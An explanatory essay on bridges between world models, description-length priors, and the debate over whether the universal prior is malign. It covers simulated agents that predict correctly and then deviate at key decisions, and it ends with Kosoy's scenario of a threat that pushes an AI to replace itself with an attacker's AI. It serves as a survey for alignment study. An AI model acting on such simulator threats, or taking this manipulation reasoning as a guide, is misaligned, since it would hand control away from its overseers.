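# Malign universal priors and the choice of the shortest bridge between world models

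## What is a bridge between world models, and how does description length choose one?

A world model is a set of possible states or histories of the world, with probabilities for them and a rule for what each would look like to an observer. A learning agent may replace its world model with a better one, as physicists replaced classical atoms with quantum fields. It then needs a bridge, which is a rule that connects the new model to the agent's observations or to the older concepts that its goals refer to. Many bridges usually fit everything the agent knows. One proposal is to follow Occam's razor and choose the bridge with the shortest description, measured as the length in bits of a computer program.

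According to an argument due mainly to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the shortest programs that fit some data may contain simulated agents, who reproduce the data to steer whoever relies on the program. Short bridges may have the same weakness, depending on what a bridge has to do and on how the agent using it measures its length and acts on the result.

### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the usual illustration. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal looks precise because one can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know chemistry but no nuclear physics. They build a world model of classical atoms that labels each carbon atom with the integer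 6 and lists every atom's neighbours. The utility function, which scores outcomes, counts the objects of type 6 that have exactly four other objects of type 6 in their lists.

The programmers must also connect this model to the agent's camera. In Arbital's example, they fix the connection by hand. The agent converts the simulated photons that strike the simulated webcam into the bits that the real webcam would send, so it can compare each hypothesis with the bits it actually receives.

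Then the agent sees experimental results that require nuclear and quantum physics to explain. A person would conclude that carbon atoms are the ones with six protons in the nucleus, and would go on counting diamonds. The agent can't do this, because every hypothesis it considers describes a world made of classical atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest such hypothesis that fits the results is an enormous computer made of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the webcam. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe around that computer, and its behavior in our universe would be hard to predict.

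The agent still predicts its webcam correctly, but it lacks a rule for finding carbon in the better physics. These tasks require two different kinds of bridge. A *bridge rule* derives an agent's observations from the physical state of a modelled universe. A *translation map* takes the states of a new world model to states of an old one, so that the agent can apply its existing utility function to the new model.

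*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, also treats the two jobs separately. It describes an agent that has self-knowledge, hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Elsewhere it discusses ontological crises, in which the things an agent values are missing from its better model. Every new observation tests a bridging hypothesis, but a map between the old and new models can be tested only where someone already knows the right translation, because no observation shows which state of the old model the world is in.

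### De Blanc's translation map

Arbital's article states that no candidate formula exists for carrying a utility function into new physics, but De Blanc (2011) gives one for very small models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc first rejects defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the model, because the agent's builders care about changes in the environment, and any input signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. The utility function therefore has to refer to states of the world, and still apply when a new model changes what those states are.

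The method works on finite-state models with n hidden states. At each step, the model receives the agent's action, moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and emits an observation with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and a single output matrix A fully specify the model.

When an agent replaces its old world model O₀ with a new model O₁, a translation map φ assigns to each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The map runs from new to old because the agent's utility function U is defined only on old states. The composition U∘φ scores a new state by taking the expected value of U over the distribution that φ assigns to it.

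The remaining work is to choose φ. De Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models and never on how anyone labels their states, and that it come close to a perfect one-to-one match when the models are nearly the same. To measure closeness, de Blanc adds a second map from old to new, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other:

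- Translating a new state into the old model, applying action x there and translating back should give nearly what the new model predicts, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.
- The models should predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. The procedure searches for the pair φ, φ⁻¹ that makes the total smallest. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in its two observation terms. The matrix dimensions do not allow it, and the surrounding text gives the version above.)

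De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a hill-climbing search sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It sent the middle square to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. Composing the utility function with this map gives a utility of 1 for the rightmost square and 0 for the rest, which matches common sense.

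De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it becomes intractable for large models. Even in the corridor example, the search ended in several local optima.

### Why the data leave a tie

The even split at the middle square reflects a tie that more searching would not break. Two maps each send the middle square to a single old square, one to the second and the other to the third. The maps are mirror images of each other and the corridor is symmetric, so de Blanc's criterion must score them equally.

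Real physics produces ties too. Arbital discusses whether a diamond maximiser that discovers neutrons should count carbon-14 as carbon, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. If every sample the programmers labelled as carbon was carbon-12, the rules "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" fit the labels equally well but define diamond differently.

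The *calibration data* are the states whose correct translation is known. If the old model has n₀ states and u states of the new model are not in the calibration data, then n₀ᵘ deterministic maps agree with all of the data. With four old states and ten uncalibrated new ones, that is about a million maps. Some are absurd, but others are systematic and still wrong, such as the indirect map, which predicts what a human would observe and returns what the human would conclude. An agent that must act on one map needs another criterion for choosing, and simplicity is the obvious candidate. In the carbon case, simplicity would favour "six protons", the shorter rule, and so settle the status of carbon-14 without anyone having considered it.

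### Measuring simplicity in bits

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, define the description length K(x) of an object x as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A short loop can print a thousand 9s, but no program for a thousand random digits is much shorter than the digits themselves. The conditional description length K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. A source that repeats one intricate picture forever might have a description length of a million bits, but a program that receives the picture as input needs to be only a few bits long. No algorithm computes K exactly, so in practice people approximate it.

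A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Description length is therefore measured on a chosen *reference machine*, a universal computer, which is one that can simulate every other computer. A designer can build any string, however complex, into a universal machine so that the string's description length on that machine is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such machines by assuming a "natural" one, but concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". A program for one machine also runs on another if an interpreter precedes it, so changing machines changes any object's description length by at most the length of an interpreter.

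The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Running time does not affect the weight, so a program that needs a billion years of computation has the same weight as a fast one of equal length.

Choosing a hypothesis also requires measuring how well it fits the data. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the *two-part code*, which adds the length of a description of the model to the length of a description of the data for a decoder that already has the model. The hypothesis with the lowest total is chosen. An empty model takes no bits to describe but leaves all the data to be written out literally, while an elaborate model may fit perfectly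 but take more bits to describe than it saves on the data. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that this is Bayesian reasoning expressed in lengths instead of probabilities. A length is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the hypothesis with the lowest total has the highest posterior probability.

These works score hypotheses about data and do not apply the code to translation maps. The application is short, though. Let W be the old world model, W′ the new one, c a candidate map and D the calibration data. The score of c is

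K(c | W, W′) + (bits needed to record D, given c).

The length is conditional because the agent already has both models. Counting the models' own lengths would add the same amount to every candidate, and a map should be able to refer to parts of the models without repeating their definitions. For example, a map that translates "carbon" as "nucleus with six protons" does not need to define a proton if W′ already contains a definition.

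A bridge rule b is scored similarly, by adding K(b | W′) to the number of bits needed to record the agent's observations given W′ and b. If the agent is still choosing its physics, the score also includes K(W′). Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes the corresponding point about prediction. The laws of physics alone can't predict what someone's webcam will record, so a hypothesis that predicts someone's observations has to describe both the universe and the observer's location in space and time.

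### A tie that one bit decides

The corridor is small enough to work through. Number the squares from the left, and suppose that the programmers have settled the translation of new squares 1, 2, 4 and 5. Two maps fit these four items and also match everything the agent can see:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left map: old square | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Right map: old square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

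The difference between the maps is harmless if the goal is to stand at the right end of the corridor, but it matters if the goal is to stand in the right half (old squares 3 and 4). An agent on the middle square has already succeeded according to the right map, but must still take a step according to the left map.

Both maps take the number of the square and subtract one if the number exceeds a constant, which is 2 for the left map and 3 for the right map. Suppose the part they share takes 20 bits on the reference machine, and the machine writes the constants 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 10, 110 and 1110. The left map then takes 22 bits and the right map 23. Neither needs any bits for the calibration data, since both reproduce the data exactly, so description length favors the left map by one bit.

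The data term matters once a map makes mistakes. A cruder rule counts from the left and stops at four, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and gets new square 4 wrong. Recording the exception takes at least 4 bits, two to pick out the square among the four calibrated ones and two to give its proper translation. If the crude rule's program were 15 bits long, it would be shorter than both accurate maps even with the exception added. The shortest two-part code can therefore use a map that contradicts a piece of calibration data, if fitting that data would add more bits to the map than recording the exception takes.

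A second reference machine differs only in that its list of constants is reversed, so 4 is encoded as 0, 3 as 10, 2 as 110 and 1 as 1110. On this machine the left map takes 23 bits and the right map 22, so the ranking reverses, although the corridor, the goal and the data are unchanged. Numbering the squares from the right on the original machine has the same effect. De Blanc's first requirement forbids this dependence on labels.

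By the interpreter argument, changing machines can lengthen the leading map by the length of one interpreter and shorten its rival by the length of the interpreter for the opposite direction. The leading map is sure to stay shorter on every machine only if its lead exceeds the sum of those two lengths. Even a simple instruction like "read the list of constants backwards" takes more than one bit to write, so a lead of a few bits reflects the choice of machine as much as anything in the two world models.

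More data normally reduces the effect of the choice of machine. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the choice matters only for short sequences, because a long run of observations outweighs any fixed number of bits. A bridge rule benefits from this because the webcam keeps sending data, but a translation map has only its calibration data, and further observations of the corridor don't add to it.

### One shortest program, or all of them

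Instead of using only the shortest map, the agent could keep every candidate and weight each in proportion to 2 to the minus its length. If we ignore all other maps, the left map would get weight 2/3 and the right map 1/3 on the first corridor machine. For the goal of standing in the right half, the middle square would then be worth 1/3, rather than the 0 it is worth under the shortest map alone. On the second machine it would be worth 2/3 rather than 1. The value still depends on the machine, but a one-bit difference in length no longer completely determines it.

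For prediction the mathematics of this choice is well understood. Solomonoff's predictor M is a mixture: it adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the data so far, and predicts the next symbol from their weighted votes. Suppose that a computable probabilistic source μ generates the data. Solomonoff's bound, proved in 1978, limits the predictor's total error over all time:

Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( M(a | past) − μ(a | past) )² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 + a constant.

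Here t runs over all time steps, a runs over the possible next symbols, and E is the average over the data that μ might generate. The proof uses the fact that the mixture contains μ with a weight of about 2 to the minus K(μ), so the probability it gives the data is always at least that fraction of the probability μ gives. The logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, up to the constant. This logarithm is a sum of one term per time step, and each term's expected value is at least the expected squared error at that step.

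Predicting with only the shortest program lacks a guarantee this strong, even though that program contributes the largest term to the mixture. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, showed that a predictor based on the length of the single shortest program converges to the truth when the source is deterministic, though the probabilities it gives to symbols that do not occur can vanish slowly. When the source is noisy, there can be a nonzero probability that the predictor never converges.

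For the two-part code, Poland and Hutter proved that the total error is finite, but their bound grows like 2 to the power K(μ), whereas Solomonoff's grows like K(μ). One of their examples shows that this gap reflects a real difference in error. It has 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, so each takes 10 bits to specify. The true hypothesis predicts an endless run of 1s. Each of the others predicts some number of 1s followed by endless 0s, with the switch at a different step for each.

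At every step exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 next. The two-part predictor compares the best hypothesis for a 0 with the best hypothesis for a 1. They have equal weight, so it gives each symbol probability one half. This continues for 1,023 steps, with a total squared error of 511.5. The failure again comes from a tie, this time between a true hypothesis and a new rival at each step. The mixture counts all the surviving hypotheses, nearly all of which predict a 1. At the first step it gives the 0 a probability of 1/1,024, and its total error is about 1.3, well under Solomonoff's limit of 10 · ln 2, or 6.9.

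Averaging has its own problem when a utility function depends on the contents of the hypotheses, as the diamond maximiser's must. Lang gives an example in the discussion under the post. Suppose one hypothesis is an even blend of two others. A mixture that gives all three a weight of 1/3 makes exactly the same predictions as one that gives the two unblended hypotheses 1/2 each. The utility function could still score the two mixtures differently, and predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

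Solomonoff's bound also limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. If the true source has a description length of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 693, ignoring the constant. The bound therefore allows the predictor to be off by more than 0.1 at about 69,000 steps in expectation, anywhere in the sequence. That number is small for a forecaster with an endless future, but it is large if simulated agents inside a heavily weighted program can choose the steps.

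## Why might simulated agents control predictions made from the shortest programs?

A predictor can satisfy Solomonoff's bound and still fail at a few steps that someone else has chosen, because one completely wrong prediction of a bit adds at most 2 to the total squared error. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that *simulated agents* might choose these steps. Simulated agents, usually called consequentialists in the literature, are goal-directed beings who arise inside a universe that a program computes. Xu (2020) expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* and collected the main objections to it.

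### The argument in five steps

Christiano's example is a camera. Someone records its bits, uses the universal prior to predict the next ones, and bases economically important decisions on the result. The *intended hypothesis* is the program that fits the data in the way its users meant. Here it computes our universe and then locates the camera. Locating the camera takes many bits, because nothing in fundamental physics singles out one device on one planet, and this leaves room for programs that arrive at the same bits by another route. The argument has five premises:

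1. Short programs compute whole universes. Because the universal prior ignores running time, a program can run simple physical laws for as long as it likes at no extra cost.
2. Some of these universes produce agents. Evolution is a simple enough regularity to appear in many of them, and agents with lasting goals tend to spread until they control much of their surroundings.
3. The agents infer that a simple output channel of their world carries weight in someone's prior. An *output channel* is the place in a computed universe from which a program reads its output, such as one cell of a grid sampled at a fixed interval. Agents who discover that their physics has a short description can also work out which channels have short descriptions.
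4. The agents predict well to gain weight. They work out what data a user of the prior would see and write those data to the simple channels, so that the programs reading these channels fit the user's observations.
5. The agents deviate at a decision that matters. Up to that point their programs have made no mistakes and have lost no weight. The false prediction costs them their weight afterwards, but by then the user has acted.

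A program that fits the data in this way is a *simulator hypothesis*. If such programs have a large share of the weight when the decision comes, the agents inside them mostly determine the prediction.

To satisfy the fourth premise, the agents only need to match the streams of data used for important decisions, since no one can match every possible stream. Christiano calls this restriction the *anthropic update*. Suppose a million of a billion possible streams matter. Many slightly different programs contain such agents, and if each group picks one of the million at random and broadcasts it, each of these streams receives a millionth of the agents' combined weight instead of a billionth. Xu guesses that the fraction of universes using a reference machine on which the agents' world is simple is between one in a million and one in a billion, and that one decision in a thousand is important.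 On these guesses, ignoring everything else would multiply the agents' weight on the remaining streams by at least a billion.

The first two premises are fairly easy to accept, but the other three attribute an unusual ambition to beings nobody has observed. Christiano answers that even if this ambition is rare, its rarity reduces their weight only as much as a small increase in program length would. If only one civilisation in a thousand tries to control the prior, their combined weight falls by a factor of a thousand, about the same as if the program were ten bits longer.

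### The shortest program may take a detour

Xu uses an invented programming language called python^10 to make it seem less strange that the shortest way to predict a camera would involve simulating an alien civilisation. The language deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row, reduces each run of ten to a single character, and passes the result to ordinary Python. A program that prints "Hello, world!" therefore needs fifty letters for the word "print".

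Python also has a command, exec, that runs any quoted text as code. A python^10 programmer can write exec in forty letters and put an ordinary Python program inside the quotation marks, where the tenfold rule does not apply. A program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 66 characters this way rather than 67. The difference grows by nine characters with each additional letter of code, so nearly every shortest program in python^10 is a Python program wrapped in exec. If the designers had given python^10 some security property that Python lacks, the shortest programs would not have it.

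A simple universe could serve the same purpose as exec. Xu lists programs that could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, a third our whole universe, and a fourth a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The fourth could be the shortest if that universe has simpler laws than ours. Unlike exec, which Python's designers built to run its text faithfully, the other universe contains a simulation of ours only if its inhabitants choose to build one, and they may alter it.

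### Sixteen bytes against a megabyte

Xu also uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate how short a program containing agents could be. The game is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a cell's next state depends only on its present state and its eight neighbours. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the smallest figure because agents can concentrate on users whose reference machine makes the agents' world simple. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in an eight-by-eight square of cells, which takes 8 bytes to specify, and an instruction to read one cell at some large interval might take 2 more. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

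When someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, their observations show that they are using this prior, on a particular machine, for a decision of this kind. Xu estimates that this information amounts to at least a megabyte, and concludes that any program that still fits the observations is at least a million bytes long. Describing a universe with agents would take up at most a thousandth of such a program. The rest could specify universes whose agents want to influence this particular decision.

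The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess. Xu supports it with evidence that ten cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and twelve for one that copies itself in a related grid world called HighLife, but both patterns are very far from intelligent life. The megabyte measures raw data, and a program can be much shorter than its output when the output follows laws. The intended hypothesis can also use whatever length the data do require. The estimate therefore makes it plausible that agents fit inside a competitive program, but it doesn't establish that their program is shorter than the intended one, which depends largely on how much code it takes to locate the camera.

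In a review under Xu's post, a reader similarly complains that the argument depends on how many programs of a given length simulate universes full of agents, and on how many users of the prior there are for those agents to influence. The reader notes that Xu estimates neither number when replying to objections.

### Added length, rival agents and the cost of computing

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for a million steps and then mislead its users without containing any instruction to switch. The program might only tell the machine to run a certain grid world from a certain starting pattern and print one cell at fixed intervals. Agents in that world decide to deviate, and computing their universe includes computing that decision. Short programs can have intricate consequences. Xu thinks, for instance, that a simulation of our whole universe probably has a shorter description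 than a simulation of the Earth alone, because the universe began in a simpler state. This answers the objection that having to encode the switch would make the program longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, but it leaves open which program is shorter overall.

Another objection is that many groups of agents with different goals would push a decision in different directions and cancel each other out, so none of them would bother. Xu offers several replies. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest universe of agents may outweigh all the others on a given reference machine. Groups with different values also care about different decisions. If a hundred groups of equal weight did want to influence the same decision, each could act with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gain, or they could strike a bargain. The first two replies seem more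 secure because they do not require civilisations in separate universes to coordinate without communicating.

The computation required is a harder objection to dismiss. Although the prior ignores running time, the agents would have to simulate other universes on computers they could otherwise use for their other goals. Xu replies that the amount of computation is roughly fixed while the results can influence many universes, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. Christiano debated the point with the AI researcher Michael Cohen in 2021, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He suggested that a civilisation could reduce the computation it expects to use by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would lower its weight by about 7 bits. Cohen answered that an agent with a slight interest in something does not normally choose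 at random to act, one time in a hundred, as if it cared about nothing else. He thought the argument repeatedly replaced sensible behaviour with such gambles and counted each as a few bits.

The agents would also need more computation if a user's observations depended on precise historical detail, because matching them would then require a very exact simulation. Christiano has granted that this could make the prior harmless once it is conditioned on real data.

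### Can the agents find and reach the channel?

The agents may be unable to control the simplest output channels. A program for the Game of Life might read one cell from the first moment, long before any life exists, or read it at every tick, faster than any machine inside the grid could set it. Xu relays Christiano's reply that the intended hypothesis faces the same difficulty. To predict a camera, a program must start reading at a particular late time and from an awkward place, so the agents' channel only has to be simpler than that. Some very large numbers also have short descriptions, so specifying a late start need not make a program much longer. To cope with the reading speed, the agents could compute their predictions in advance and broadcast them later, or use the simplest channel they can control.

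A deeper difficulty, raised by Cohen, is that the agents cannot learn what the channel is. The machine he describes computes the universe on work tapes and writes its output to a separate tape that it never reads. The agents could in principle reconstruct every rule of their physics, but the output rules leave no trace in their world. If the machine has ten internal states and reads three binary tapes, it can be in 80 situations, and in each it may write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible output rules, and the agents have no evidence to favour any of them. Cohen concluded that intelligence gives them no advantage, since their guesses can't be better than the distribution from which the rule was drawn.

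Christiano replied that none of these rules reads a camera's bits either. A machine that does so needs many extra states to find the camera, so the relevant comparison is among all the ways of adding such machinery. Some of them read one camera on Earth, but Christiano believes that vastly more read something a determined civilisation could control, such as the highest-energy events in the history of its universe or a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter. The civilisation does not need to know which rule applies, because it can write to many channels at once and ignore those it cannot reach. He conceded that the camera is easier to pick out because it appears earlier in history and in a less crowded world, but he considered these advantages small.

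Cohen is right that the agents could not learn which rule applies to them, however much they studied. But Christiano's argument requires only that the channels the agents can control have more total weight than one arbitrary camera. That seems plausible, though neither Cohen nor Christiano calculated the two weights.

### Does enough data remove the agents?

In a review under Xu's post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth appealed to Solomonoff's guarantee that, with enough data, the predictor does as well as the best program in any computable world. Agents who use their position to distort predictions make errors, which reduce their weight, so they have no lasting influence. But the guarantee assumes a computable source, and Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so the guarantee does not apply when the world's behaviour depends on the predictor's output. Wentworth inferred that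 malign agents result from a known weakness, the predictor's inability to model worlds that contain it, and that fixing this weakness would eliminate them.

Christiano disagreed, arguing that agents can predict correctly wherever an error would be exposed and deviate only at important decisions for which no one ever supplies the right answer, so they lose nothing however much data arrives. Wentworth accepted that feedback was more central to the problem than his own explanation. He now said that to remove the agents, the training data must include every class of decision they could recognise, with the correct answers. Even then, no one could calculate how much data would be enough, because the guarantee contains an uncomputable constant.

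### Agents who cannot compute the prior

In Christiano's argument, the agents search other universes for people who use the universal prior. In August 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the agents could not find any such people. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists nostalgebraist's post as one of ten variations on Christiano's argument. Another of the ten, by David Matolcsi, presents the argument as a special case of a simpler one.

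No algorithm computes the universal prior, and agents in a computed universe can do only what algorithms can do. According to nostalgebraist, this leaves two possibilities. If the users live in universes that are not computable, they can consult the real prior, but the agents cannot simulate them. If the users live in computable universes, they rely on some substitute, which the agents can simulate. The agents' behaviour then affects the real prior, but they have studied the substitute and want to influence that. No presentation of the argument shows that influence over one gives influence over the other.

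The post gives two reasons to expect a mismatch:

- Simulation is slow. The agents' universe contains a simulation of the user's universe, in which a procedure runs many programs, including the one that computes the agents' universe. That inner copy runs far more slowly than the original. By the time it reaches the moment when the user's procedure reads the channel, the same moment lies in the agents' distant past, and they can no longer change what they wrote.
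- Practical users want answers quickly. A method good enough for real decisions would favour fast programs, and a program that computes a whole universe, irrelevant galaxies included, is extremely slow. The users whom agents can simulate would therefore give the agents' program little weight.

A general puzzle underlies both reasons. If one item in a search can predict the whole search well enough to steer it, the searcher could discard the other items and consult only that one. The argument therefore works only if steering the prior takes less computing power than using it, and nostalgebraist had not seen anyone show that this is possible.

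Commenters replied that such gaps are common. One imagined ten experts competing to advise a government. An expert can guess which signals the officials trust and where rivals are weak without building a copy of the government. Similarly, agents could avoid the slow nested simulation by reasoning in general terms about which universes contain users and what those users see. The same commenter defended the uncomputable prior as an idealisation, like those scientists use when the exact problem is too hard.

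In reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that in applied mathematics a small correction sometimes changes the whole character of a solution. A frictionless model of air flowing over a wing, for example, omits a thin layer at the surface and so gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Here, each approximation of the prior contains agents who use a coarser approximation, which contains agents who use a still coarser one, and so on, and nobody knows whether the errors stay small. The commenter pointed to chess programs that search several moves ahead and then model both players as moving at random. These programs play well, although the deepest layer of their calculation is crude.

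Work on the philosophy of induction supports nostalgebraist's worry about idealisation. Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the theory as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and shows that the attempt fails. The proof extends Hilary Putnam's argument that for any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence that defeats it. Two standard defences of the prior are that versions built on different reference machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that these defences conflict, because the approximations do not always converge. A result about the ideal prior therefore may not hold for a real predictor.

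The discussion came closest to agreement on a version that drops the ideal prior. In this version the user is also computable, but naive. It works out which universe it probably inhabits and acts on the answer without considering that someone may have arranged the evidence. nostalgebraist found this coherent but less alarming. If manipulators and users are both reasoners trying to locate themselves among computable universes, all of them would prefer a world without manipulation, and those who expect others to reason as they do have a reason not to manipulate. The threat then comes from agents who can safely assume they will never be victims themselves.

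### Wyeth's partial change of mind

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) reports that Wyeth had long rejected the argument for a different reason. The reasoning was that if the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it assigns a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners interfere, then everyone should take that possibility seriously, and the prior contains no error for anyone to exploit.

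Wyeth now thinks there is a mistake. Whatever makes predictions about our universe is a physical part of it, but Solomonoff's prior has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its observations could just as well come from the interior of a star or a cloud of dust. It therefore assigns a low probability to receiving data from a robot's sensors, and when such data arrive, it gives more weight to hypotheses that made them likelier. One such hypothesis is a universe whose inhabitants simulate only the viewpoints of decision-makers. Wyeth compares the reasoning to an argument for God from the fact that one is a thinking being rather than a rock. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines related failures in AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a predictor like Solomonoff's.

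The change of mind is partial because the argument still asks a great deal of the simulating universe, which Wyeth calls Adversaria:

1. It must be computationally simple.
2. It must evolve intelligent life without help. If the program had to spell out what intelligence is, pointing directly at the real predictor would be shorter.
3. Life must probably evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits.
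4. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
5. They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
6. They may have to coordinate with similar civilisations in other universes, which is difficult if none of them can compute the prior that they all hope to influence.

Predictoria, the universe in which someone uses the prior, must also be computable and preferably simple. Its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

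Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they look. Xu's point about large numbers weakens the third: specifying a step such as 10¹⁰⁰ takes few bits, so a program can start reading there, and agents who evolved long before can still be around at that step. Xu also observes that the argument needs only one suitable universe, so it holds even if nearly all universes fail to meet the conditions. But that universe must have enough weight in the prior to compete with the intended hypothesis, and each further condition leaves fewer universes to choose from.

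Wyeth adds that the simulator hypothesis weakens over time. A complete version must specify when the agents will intervene, and few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 moments have descriptions under ten bits long. Moments with short descriptions therefore become rarer as the history grows, and a user who sees them pass without interference should gradually conclude that no one will interfere. But description lengths grow so slowly that the worry could last for many years, especially around important decisions.

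Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Any real predictor would have to approximate Solomonoff's, and Wyeth leaves open whether the argument applies to such approximations. Either way, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Christiano had similarly conceded, in the discussion under Xu's post, that the problem seemed unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, and he thought its designers would have other reasons to avoid that.

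## How much of the simulators' advantage comes from the cost of the bridge?

A program that computes our universe can't predict what a camera records without a bridge rule, and that rule is probably longer than the laws of physics. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy attributes the simulated agents' advantage to this extra length. Kosoy points out that physicists like theories with short equations, but the equations describe quantum fields and don't mention cameras. A rule that turns the state of the fields into pixel values has to pick out one device in the universe and describe how its sensor and wiring produce bits.

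Simulated agents run a simulation of the AI they want to influence, calculate what its camera would record, and write the result into some easily described physical property of their own world. Kosoy suggests something like electron spins. A program that reads the spins needs the laws of the agents' universe and a short rule for finding the spins, but no description of a camera.

If this makes the agents' program 100 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis, the universal prior gives it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as much weight. Kosoy uses the 100 bits as an illustration. Christiano has said he assigns significant probability to a ratio at least that large.

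### Where the missing bits go

According to *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI*, the agents work out the information in the bridge rule themselves. They decide which predictions in other universes are worth influencing, find the devices that feed those predictions, and calculate what the devices record. They do this while their program runs, so it adds nothing to the program's length. The intended program contains no agents to do this work, so its text must include the rule.

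The intended program could also be the shorter one. If it were 332 bits shorter, the agents could alter only the hundredth decimal place of the predictor's probabilities.

A bridge rule has to locate the observer and convert physical states into bits. The agents save on conversion because they choose where to write and in what format. They save on location, which Christiano calls the anthropic update, because they care about some observers much more than others. Kosoy illustrates the saving on location with a fable in which wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being learns the world's simple laws, but they don't explain why it woke up as the summoned being and not as a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It then works out that many simple universes contain civilisations with a motive to simulate exactly its point of view, and concludes that it is in such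 a simulation. A milkmaid in the same world has much less reason to think so, because hardly anyone would gain by deceiving her.

### A kilobyte of early mistakes

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, whose joint theory does without bridge rules, consider the objection that the length of a bridge rule doesn't matter. Finding one computer and describing its sensors might take a kilobyte. Solomonoff's predictor needs to make only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to do as well as a program of that length. A camera that sends a million bits a second delivers a kilobyte in 8 milliseconds, so the predictor should learn the bridge rule quickly.

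They reply that practical learning algorithms have weaker guarantees. Thompson sampling, for example, picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. In one well-known guarantee, the time needed grows with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty in bits. Learning can take much longer on other tasks. An agent that must guess a 20-bit password, and learns only whether each attempt succeeds, may need about a million attempts to learn those 20 bits.

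Their more important reply is that data eliminate only the hypotheses that predict badly. Once early mistakes have eliminated those, the intended hypothesis and the simulator hypothesis both remain, with their relative weights unchanged. If the simulator hypothesis is 500 bits shorter, it still has 2⁵⁰⁰ times the weight of the intended one. Further data may do little to separate the two, because the agents can do great damage with only rare false predictions.

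In the interview, Kosoy describes how one false prediction could be enough. The agents arrange their simulation so that something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a different AI they choose, and something horrible happens if it refuses. The AI expects its future to go the same way and replaces itself. It then sees that the prediction was false, but the new AI is already in control. Filan adds that if the threat were terrible enough, the AI might never discover it was false, because it would never disobey.

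### Few simple universes and many complicated ones

A commenter under *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* objects that there are "too many pigeons and not enough holes". Far more observers have long descriptions than short ones, so agents in simple universes can imitate only a small fraction of them.

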